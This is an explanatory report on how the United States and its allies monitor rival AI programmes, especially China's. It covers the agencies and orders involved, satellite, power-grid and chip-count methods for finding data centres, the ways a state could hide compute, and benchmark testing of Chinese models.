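# How governments monitor rival AI programmes and use what they learn for strategic warning and export controls

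## Who watches foreign AI programmes, and what are they looking for?

Governments monitor foreign AI programmes to find out what AI systems other countries can build, how soon, and with what equipment. The American effort is the best documented, and China is its main target. National leaders want warning of advances that could upset the military or economic balance. Trade officials want to know which foreign buyers should have American AI chips.

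Laws, presidential orders and agency web pages show which agency is responsible for what. Journalists and former officials have described a little of how the work is done. The methods are mostly secret, so outsiders infer them from what the same agencies did in earlier decades.

### What goes into frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the programmes that build them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values, run enormous amounts of text, code and images through the model, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Further training on tasks with checkable answers makes it better at reasoning and at working through long jobs.

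All this takes electricity and compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts compare other chips against, draws up to 700 watts. Not counting cooling, 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, about as much as 55,000 to 60,000 American homes use on average.

Data is another input, and it can include the outputs of a stronger model; training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Methods, meaning the design of the model and the recipe for training it, are also an input, and good ones let a developer achieve more with the others. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025 had cost far less than their American rivals. The piece appeared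 in the months after those releases. The last input is people, since few researchers have run training at this scale. Chips and power stations are bulky, which makes them much easier for a foreign observer to track than a training method that a researcher can memorise and take abroad.

Private companies build most frontier AI, in China as in the United States. They have the engineers, the capital to buy chips and the paying customers to justify buying more. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), a report for the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, put private investment in AI in 2022 at eighteen times its 2013 level. Governments mostly act as funders, customers and regulators. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, and its home city, Hangzhou, offers model developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in computing vouchers, as The Cipher Brief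 reported.

Unlike a Soviet missile programme, which sat in military sites and state design bureaus, an AI company publishes papers, advertises jobs and sells to the public, so a patient reader can learn a lot about it without spying. Part of the difficulty for American analysts is getting help at home. The people best able to interpret a Chinese advance often work for American AI companies, and a contributor to The Cipher Brief complained that analysts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting them.

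### How agencies collect

Intelligence services sort their work by where the information comes from.

- **Open-source intelligence** draws on public or purchasable material. In 2023 Chinese media ran profiles of DeepSeek that gave the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres, and described its ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth.
- **Imagery** comes from satellites and aircraft. A series of pictures of a building site can show the substation and cooling plant of a new data centre, and from those an analyst can estimate how many chips it could run.
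- **Signals intelligence** comes from intercepted communications and electronic data. An example would be messages in which a broker and a buyer arrange to move restricted chips through a third country.
- **Human sources** are people who pass on what they know, such as an engineer who describes a training run that the company has not announced.
- **Measurement and signature intelligence** records physical traces, including heat, sound and radiation. Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses leaves it as heat, so a thermal sensor may show whether a finished building is in use.

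The examples for signals, human sources and heat only illustrate what each method could yield, because agencies seldom publish such cases. Diplomats use the phrase "national technical means", which comes from Cold War arms control, for satellites, interception and other remote methods that a state uses without the other side's cooperation.

### Who does what in the United States

The US intelligence community has eighteen agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Usher and colleagues write that most of the large ones developed around one kind of intelligence collection. Several agencies therefore each receive part of the evidence about a foreign AI company.

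The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, recruits human sources and writes analysis that draws on every kind of intelligence. In 2021 its director, William Burns, set up a mission centre for China. The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, handles signals intelligence. Its AI Security Center does largely defensive work, helping American developers protect their systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets imagery, much of it from satellites operated by the National Reconnaissance Office.

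The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates foreign spying and the theft of trade secrets, mainly inside the United States. This work can also help reveal the state of a rival's AI programme, since what a rival tries to steal is a clue to what it cannot yet make. The clues may be incomplete. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

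The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates all of these, with fewer staff than it had at the start of 2025. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put its staff at slightly under 2,000 in January 2025 and around 1,500 that August, with another 200 jobs to be cut. ODNI (2025) announced a reduction of more than 40 percent, a larger cut than those staff numbers imply.

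ODNI's specialists on this subject work in the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, which survived the cuts and still had a page on ODNI's website in August 2026. ODNI calls the office, directed by Ricky Gill, a "top-tier mission priority". One group coordinates the agencies' work on AI, quantum technology, supply chains, sanctions and other subjects. Another leads the agencies' analysis for the committee that screens foreign investment, and assesses information and services for the Commerce Department. The office also supports trade negotiations, so it serves both officials who want to close deals and officials whose job is to block some of them.

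In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also took on the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). He now oversees assessments of foreign AI and leads discussions of the policies that draw on them. American practice has usually kept those jobs apart so that analysts don't feel pressure to fit their findings to a policy, and it is too early to judge the new arrangement.

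The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls, but the department is not one of the eighteen intelligence agencies. It has a small intelligence office that connects it to them. The Cipher Brief's contributor wanted that office enlarged and more BIS staff given security clearances, so that they could tell intelligence collectors what BIS needs to know. Commerce also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, including foreign ones. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed by the Trump administration in June 2025. CAISI can do much of its work on China without secret sources, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

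Allied intelligence services do similar work, especially those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes alliance.

### The orders and laws that set their tasks

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) | October 2024 | No longer in force |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Policy paper without legal force of its own |
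| Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | Law in force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | June 2026 | Order in force |
| Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 | 2026 | Bill, not yet law |

President Biden's NSM-25 ordered, among much else, a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would better recognise foreign threats to the American AI industry. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), explained the change by calling NSM-25 outdated and a burden on the government's adoption of AI.

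Section 4(e) of the new order is the clearest public instruction to intelligence collectors. Under it, the Director of National Intelligence "shall prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the whole "AI technology stack". The order defines the stack to include chips, servers, cloud services and networks, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. The instruction also covers foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The definition does not mention skilled people or electricity, though the "etc." after its list of infrastructure could cover power supply.

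It is hard to tell from outside how much this changed. Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many of the order's other tasks but none for this one. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more. Most of the order is about getting AI for American agencies' own use. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the FBI and ODNI must build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, but the White House text gives the purpose as obtaining the companies' models. A separate clause provides for sharing threat intelligence, including about hostile distillation, with willing companies.

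The White House had already recommended in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI work together to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and that Commerce work with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls. NSPM-11 turned part of that advice into an order in June 2026.

The U.S. Congress has been more specific about who should receive the results. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which contains that year's intelligence act, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for collecting intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The strategy had to cover sharing that intelligence with other departments, including those responsible for export control. The deadline fell in mid-February 2026. Lawmakers asked for a copy for their own committees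 but did not require a public version.

The same law created a mission manager for all intelligence collection on China, a post that lapses at the end of 2030. It also required the director to send Congress a list of Chinese businesses, universities and other organisations that support China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, and to update it in each of the next two years. The NSA must write guidance on defending AI technology from theft by foreign states, and agencies must remove the DeepSeek app from their national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. Congress also ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, on Chinese biotechnology. It did not order one on Chinese AI, although it let the director add related fields.

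The next intelligence act is worth watching because a statute binds the agencies until it expires or Congress changes it, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum in one line, as Trump did with NSM-25. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version on 20 July, and its chairman, Rick Crawford, spoke of "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate version would require the director to analyse the risks of an export licence for AI technology at least 90 days before Commerce granted it. The senators also proposed a counterintelligence office inside Commerce and a three-year pilot in which the NSA would share threat intelligence with frontier developers. In the text that the House Rules Committee posted in December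 2026, the intelligence act was still a division of a larger defence bill.

It is harder to tell how much the United States spends on monitoring foreign AI than which agencies have the authority to do it. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, but the breakdown is classified. In early 2025 a contributor to The Cipher Brief judged that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats. Orders issued since then favour a shift towards AI, but they are poor evidence of how many analysts have been reassigned.

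### Why China comes first

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, ODNI called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies cited China's large pool of talent, its datasets, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. A year earlier they had said China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, Clayton also argued for a sharper focus on China's economic challenge and on AI, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026).

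Public statements about Russia focus more on how it uses AI than on what it can build. American analysts have pointed to its use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and in 2024 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, described Russian use of AI tools in influence operations in Ukraine. Less is public about Iran and North Korea. The Senate Intelligence Committee grouped both with China and Russia in proposed rules against economic espionage, and wrote more generally of adversary countries that had used or illicitly acquired American AI for hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons design. This suggests concern about misuse and theft, but does not show that anyone in Washington expects Iran or North Korea to build a rival frontier model.

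### The questions

Policymakers want to know how advanced a foreign programme is and how fast it is progressing. Analysts often answer the first question with a capability gap, the estimated time by which one country's best models trail another's. The rate of progress matters because the implications of a gap depend on whether it is widening or about to close.

Governments also want to know how a model will be used. The same model can write software for a bank or search for weaknesses in a power grid, so measuring its ability does not establish what its owners intend. Evidence of intent can come from procurement records, human sources and the list of bodies that support the Chinese military.

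The last question is whose chips the programme runs on, which bears directly on export controls. These rules require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and restricts exports to named foreign organisations through the BIS Entity List.

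To enforce such rules, officials have to know where the chips are. Sellers and middlemen may send controlled goods to a user or use that the rules do not allow, which is called diversion. A Chinese developer may also get remote access to American chips by renting them in a data centre in another country. In that case only data crosses the Chinese border, so customs inspections would not detect it.

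## Can a country hide the data centres and chips that frontier AI needs?

Any country would find it hard to hide a new data centre of 100 megawatts or more, because satellites can photograph the building site for a year or longer before the first chip runs. Data centres below about 10 megawatts are easier to hide than to find. Hiding what happens inside a known data centre is easier still.

Two groups of researchers have produced nearly all the public evidence. One tracks the AI industry and measures data centres from commercial satellite images, mostly in the United States, where researchers can check their estimates against permits and company statements. The other studies how countries could police a treaty limiting AI, and often assumes they would have inspectors or access to electricity meters, which American agencies don't have in China. Intelligence agencies have better satellites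 than either group, as well as intercepted communications and informants, so they can probably find more than these studies suggest, though how much more is secret.

### Photographing the site

Visible-light images work best while a data centre is going up. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Commercial images at 50 centimetres per pixel or better show the equipment around a finished hall. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, tells analysts to look for rows of backup generators, a substation that takes power from the grid, and cooling units topped with fans. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

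FAS tried this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was still nearing completion in August, so an analyst relying on the press release would have misjudged progress by months.

To estimate a site's computing capacity, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centres, starts with the cooling equipment, because heat output tracks power use. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products converts those measurements into cooling capacity. The analyst divides this by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to get the power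 available to the computers, called IT power. The analyst then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, to get the site's peak power.

An estimate based on the seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, came to 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for a building of that size.

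Overhead photographs of a data centre don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's purchases, and often cannot tell who rents the machines. Heavy cooling suggests AI work, because ordinary servers give off less heat for their floor space, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training models or running finished ones to answer users (inference).

An owner can make a data centre harder to recognise in satellite images by putting the substation and some of the cooling indoors. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Clouds also block visible-light images. The biggest weakness of satellite imagery is that analysts have to know where to look. FAS doubts that imagery alone can find even a very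 large unreported data centre, because the buildings may look too generic.

### Heat, electricity and signals

Infrared sensors work even at night, but older civilian ones are too coarse to show whether a finished data hall is running. Landsat-8's thermal pixels, for example, are 100 metres across. In March 2026 SatVu launched a satellite with 3.5-metre pixels, and FAS thinks data halls, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, though it has not tested this. Even a clear hot spot would not show what the building is for, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also run hot around the clock. An operator trying to hide a data centre could build it among them or release its heat into deep water.

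Electricity records could reveal far smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a cluster of just 16 H100 chips, with its servers and cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Its load stands out because it stays high day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing time. Utilities already look for loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount that customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to trace cannabis farms that were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such farms at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

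Power data may show whether a facility is training AI models or running inference, which photographs cannot do. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could tell the two apart by how power use at a facility's meter varied over time.

An intelligence agency would struggle to get reliable readings. Parshall assumes trustworthy data from a country's own grid, but a foreign agency would have to hack the utility or recruit someone inside it, and a government hiding a programme could falsify the records. An operator can also leave the grid and generate power on site, but that creates other evidence. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had permission for 15.

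Interception reveals little about the computing itself, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the operator can also disconnect the cluster from outside networks altogether. Builders, suppliers and engineers still have to talk to one another, and their communications are harder to cut off. A single message naming the customer could settle a question that analysts had been unable to answer from imagery for a year.

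If the chips are underground, satellites may still spot the digging, the lorries removing rock, and later the vents or pipes that carry away heat. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of compressors and fans. The sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. Rubber mounts or other dampers could weaken the signal, and the vibration doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

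### Counting chips at the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. They estimate that fewer than twenty factories are needed to make AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. An analyst who knows how many chips or memory stacks these factories produced can set an upper limit on a country's stock of chips without finding any of its data centres.

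SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated the Chinese company Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Based on memory supply, Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Such counts do not show where the chips went. Smuggling and old stockpiles introduce errors, and chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia are not part of the stock inside China. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in a general category for China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. They guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted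 for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster and far too high to be reassuring.

### From a picture to a training run

Suppose that imagery points to a site with 100 megawatts of total power. Analysts express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. At 1.8 kilowatts for each one, all overheads included, the site holds about 55,600. To find how much training it could do in 90 days, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed that training actually achieves (here 40 percent), and by the number of seconds:

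55,600 × (989 × 10¹² operations per second) × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The constants hold up reasonably well. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 to cover cooling and the rest of the building. The result is 1.74 to 2.03 kilowatts per chip, so 1.8 is towards the low end and may overstate the number of chips, which could be as low as 49,000.

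The speed is more open to dispute. An H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. If utilisation stayed at 40 percent, the higher speed would double the answer to 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The power needed per H100-equivalent also depends on the chips used. Epoch AI's figures work out to 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and 0.84 at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site. The table applies the same factor of 1.2 to 1.4 to both and uses the 16-bit speed throughout.

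| 100-megawatt site | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.8 | 55,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Starting example, half empty | 1.8 | 27,800 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Newer American chips, as at Colossus 2 | 1.0–1.2 | 85,000–99,000 | 2.6–3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 2.5–2.9 | 34,000–40,000 | 1.0–1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei chips, half empty | 2.5–2.9 | 17,000–20,000 | 0.5–0.6 × 10²⁶ |

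The real difference may be wider, because the Huawei chips at Horinger (the Ascend 910B and 910C) don't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so they can't get the same doubling in training.

An analyst could therefore get answers that differ by a factor of six from the same estimate of power. That range is tolerable for some questions but not others. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Every row of the table exceeds the limits in two of them, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and stays under the 10²⁷ limit in the other two. But a sixfold error would badly distort an estimate of how far a Chinese developer trails an American one.

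An empty hall is the hardest of these possibilities to rule out using overhead imagery. The cooling equipment shows what the building was meant to hold, but companies often install it before the chips arrive.

### What imagery finds and misses in China

Horinger is a good test because Epoch AI has tracked each building. Its *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. By June 2025 the first AI building appeared to be running, since it was complete and some of its cooling fans showed the coloured smears that moving parts leave in satellite images. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it. By August three buildings were operating, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power. Another zone of the campus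 lacked the cooling capacity that AI work would need.

Colossus 2 has an estimated 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is between 5 and 6 percent of its size. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 7 percent. That would fit the 104,000 H100-equivalents expected at Horinger when a fourth building opens, around the end of December 2026.

These estimates rely on photographs and a good deal of published information. A local government announced that one building had passed its completion checks, and Epoch AI lowered its chip counts because a published figure showed that about 76 percent of racks in the area were in use. Analysts would not have this kind of information about a secret military site.

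Epoch AI's database is missing most of China's capacity. Three of the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of maps based on the data, attributes this low count to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. By 3 December the database covered 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

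Analysts usually need a human source to learn what a site is for. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the computing capacity of Horinger, if the chips perform as Epoch AI assumes. People familiar with the project said that DeepSeek wanted the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. The finished building would look the same in a satellite image for either use, and DeepSeek could later switch to training without altering it.

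National totals are a poor substitute for site-by-site evidence, although officials cite them when arguing about how strict export controls should be. Strider, a company that sells intelligence drawn from public sources, and the Special Competitive Studies Project have put China's AI computing capacity at 750 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), which on its face is about seven times China's official target of 105.

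The two figures probably measure different things. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's 2025 goal for computing of all kinds was 300 EFLOPS, measured with 32-bit numbers. 105 is 35 percent of 300, so it looks like the AI share of that goal, measured the same way. Estimates for AI chips more often use 16-bit numbers, which the chips process much faster. An H100 performs about 67 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second and 989 trillion at 16 bits.

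Taken literally, 105 EFLOPS at 32 bits would require about 1.6 million H100s, while 750 EFLOPS at 16 bits would require only about 760,000, so the smaller figure could represent more chips. Chinese chips have different ratios of 16-bit to 32-bit performance, and a total may also include halls still under construction, so the gap does not prove that there is a secret surplus.

### How many buildings would someone have to search?

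Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Pilz and Heim were only 70 percent confident in the first range and thought it was probably too low, partly because Chinese sites were missing. The construction boom since then has surely raised the number.

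A team of imagery analysts can manage a list of a thousand or so large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5,500 if cooling and other overheads are included. The cooling plant at a site that size is conspicuous because the chips fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. At 1 megawatt, a site needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, everything fits into a 12-metre container and uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which the United States alone has millions.

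The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes largely from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test barely covers sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that agencies may do better.

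The owners of those sites had not tried to disguise them either. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult.

### Places to hide

A data centre on the seabed would be very hard to detect once it was running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents using 150 to 200 megawatts, spread over 75 to 100 steel pods. If all 200 megawatts of heat entered a band of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would usually be even smaller.

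Sound is a slightly better clue. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum, probably inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

Building and repairing the underwater cluster would be much harder to hide. Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and analysts can track them. Large training runs also need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. The operator would have to haul up pods or install many spare parts in advance. Highlander, the only company that runs such sites commercially,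 had just 2.3 megawatts in operation at its partly submerged Shanghai facility in May 2026.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in and replace a part. A mine provides a cover story for the digging, and an industrial building needs even less of one because deliveries and staff attract no attention.

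Parshall's work suggests that about fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, use enough electricity to hide a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 32 megawatts, and its host should use at least five times as much for the cluster to go unnoticed on the electricity bill. China probably has many more suitable sites, since it makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium.

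Chips may be easiest to hide inside a data centre that is already known. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* describes how an operator could keep undeclared chips in an ordinary server room, in a secret room, or in a part of the building that inspectors had already visited. Detection is even harder for a foreign agency without inspectors, because its analysts may estimate the building's power accurately and still not know that one hall is used for army work.

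The remaining option is to split the chips among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally swaps updates with the others, over internet connections an ordinary business might have. Parshall calculated that 131 sites with 16 H100s each could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years, using 8-bit numbers. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip cluster.

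Inspectors who could go anywhere would still probably find a hidden cluster. With 131 clusters among 235,000 hosts, each random visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. About 5,300 visits over two years would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming that inspectors never overlook a cluster in a building they visit. By comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and finding one of them would take 24,000 visits a year. American inspectors cannot visit Chinese factories at random, so these numbers apply to a future treaty, not to present-day spying.

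### How long could a secret programme last?

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of how long inspectors would take to find a hidden data centre. The closest is Parshall's two-year window, which is a deadline for the inspectors and not a forecast of when they would succeed. Its length comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting. If chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods and more money will overtake a slow run before it finishes. Parshall puts the limit at about two years under a treaty that held back all three, compared with about four and a half months at today's rates of improvement.

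That makes small hidden sites much less attractive while the AI race is open. On Parshall's assumptions about speed and utilisation, a developer would need about 10,700 H100s to finish 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months. At 1.8 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 19 megawatts, enough that satellites would have a good chance of finding them if they were all in one new building.

The warning time depends on whether the programme needs new buildings. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first working AI building, so an agency watching the area would have had that long to work out what was being built. A government that moved chips into an existing factory would give no such notice, and its rivals would have to rely on chip counts, intercepted messages or an informant.

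## How can agencies judge models, methods and plans they cannot photograph?

Agencies can judge a foreign AI model fairly accurately once its developer releases it, because they can test it themselves. The methods behind it are harder to follow, and a model that a company has built but not released may stay unknown for months.

A better training method may not change anything a satellite can see. If engineers learn to get the same result from half the computing, the building and its cooling fans stay the same. An unreleased model is a set of files that would fit on a large hard drive. Training can also be physically small. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the basis for the model that surprised Washington in January 2025, describes a run of about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 3.7 megawatts, well below the level at which analysts can reliably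 identify a data centre from above.

### Reading what Chinese researchers publish

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang managed open-source collection of Chinese scientific material for the CIA before they moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hannas and Chang (2023) argued in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* that analysts who depend on official statements and a few translations miss much of what Chinese researchers discuss openly in their own language. Hannas and Chang work from the originals, citing sources such as the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, a newspaper essay by the AI scientist Zhu Songchun, and a Chinese journal article on how the country tracks foreign technology.

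In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach artificial general intelligence through large language models. They also described research that outsiders had mostly ignored, on general AI that would learn from little data and on merging human and machine intelligence. The list of language-model projects looks like the more useful warning so far, because the Chinese models that have come closest to the American frontier are all large language models.

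Reading Chinese-language sources does not settle how big the American lead in AI is. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. Xiao and Ding had also written a detailed survey of Chinese language models, which found that the best were "not far behind the state of the art". Hannas and Chang quoted this finding as evidence that the lead was fragile, but their main complaint was that nobody in Washington had the means to know how long it would last.

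Hannas and Chang estimate that probably fewer than 100 Americans have the language skills to analyse Chinese science and technology, while some 100,000 people in China monitor foreign work. Both numbers are rough and several years old, and Hannas and Chang were arguing for a new national centre to do this sort of analysis.

Journalists have since used the same method on China's AI companies. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, from patents to job advertisements, and found descriptions of increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But a company with a valuable training method has good reason not to publish it, and a job advertisement is evidence only of a plan, which may fail.

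### Testing released models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, runs foreign models through benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, and compares their scores with those of American models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In results CAISI published that December, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0 against GPT-5's 73.5.

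In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It was also cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, so the earlier finding on cost no longer held.

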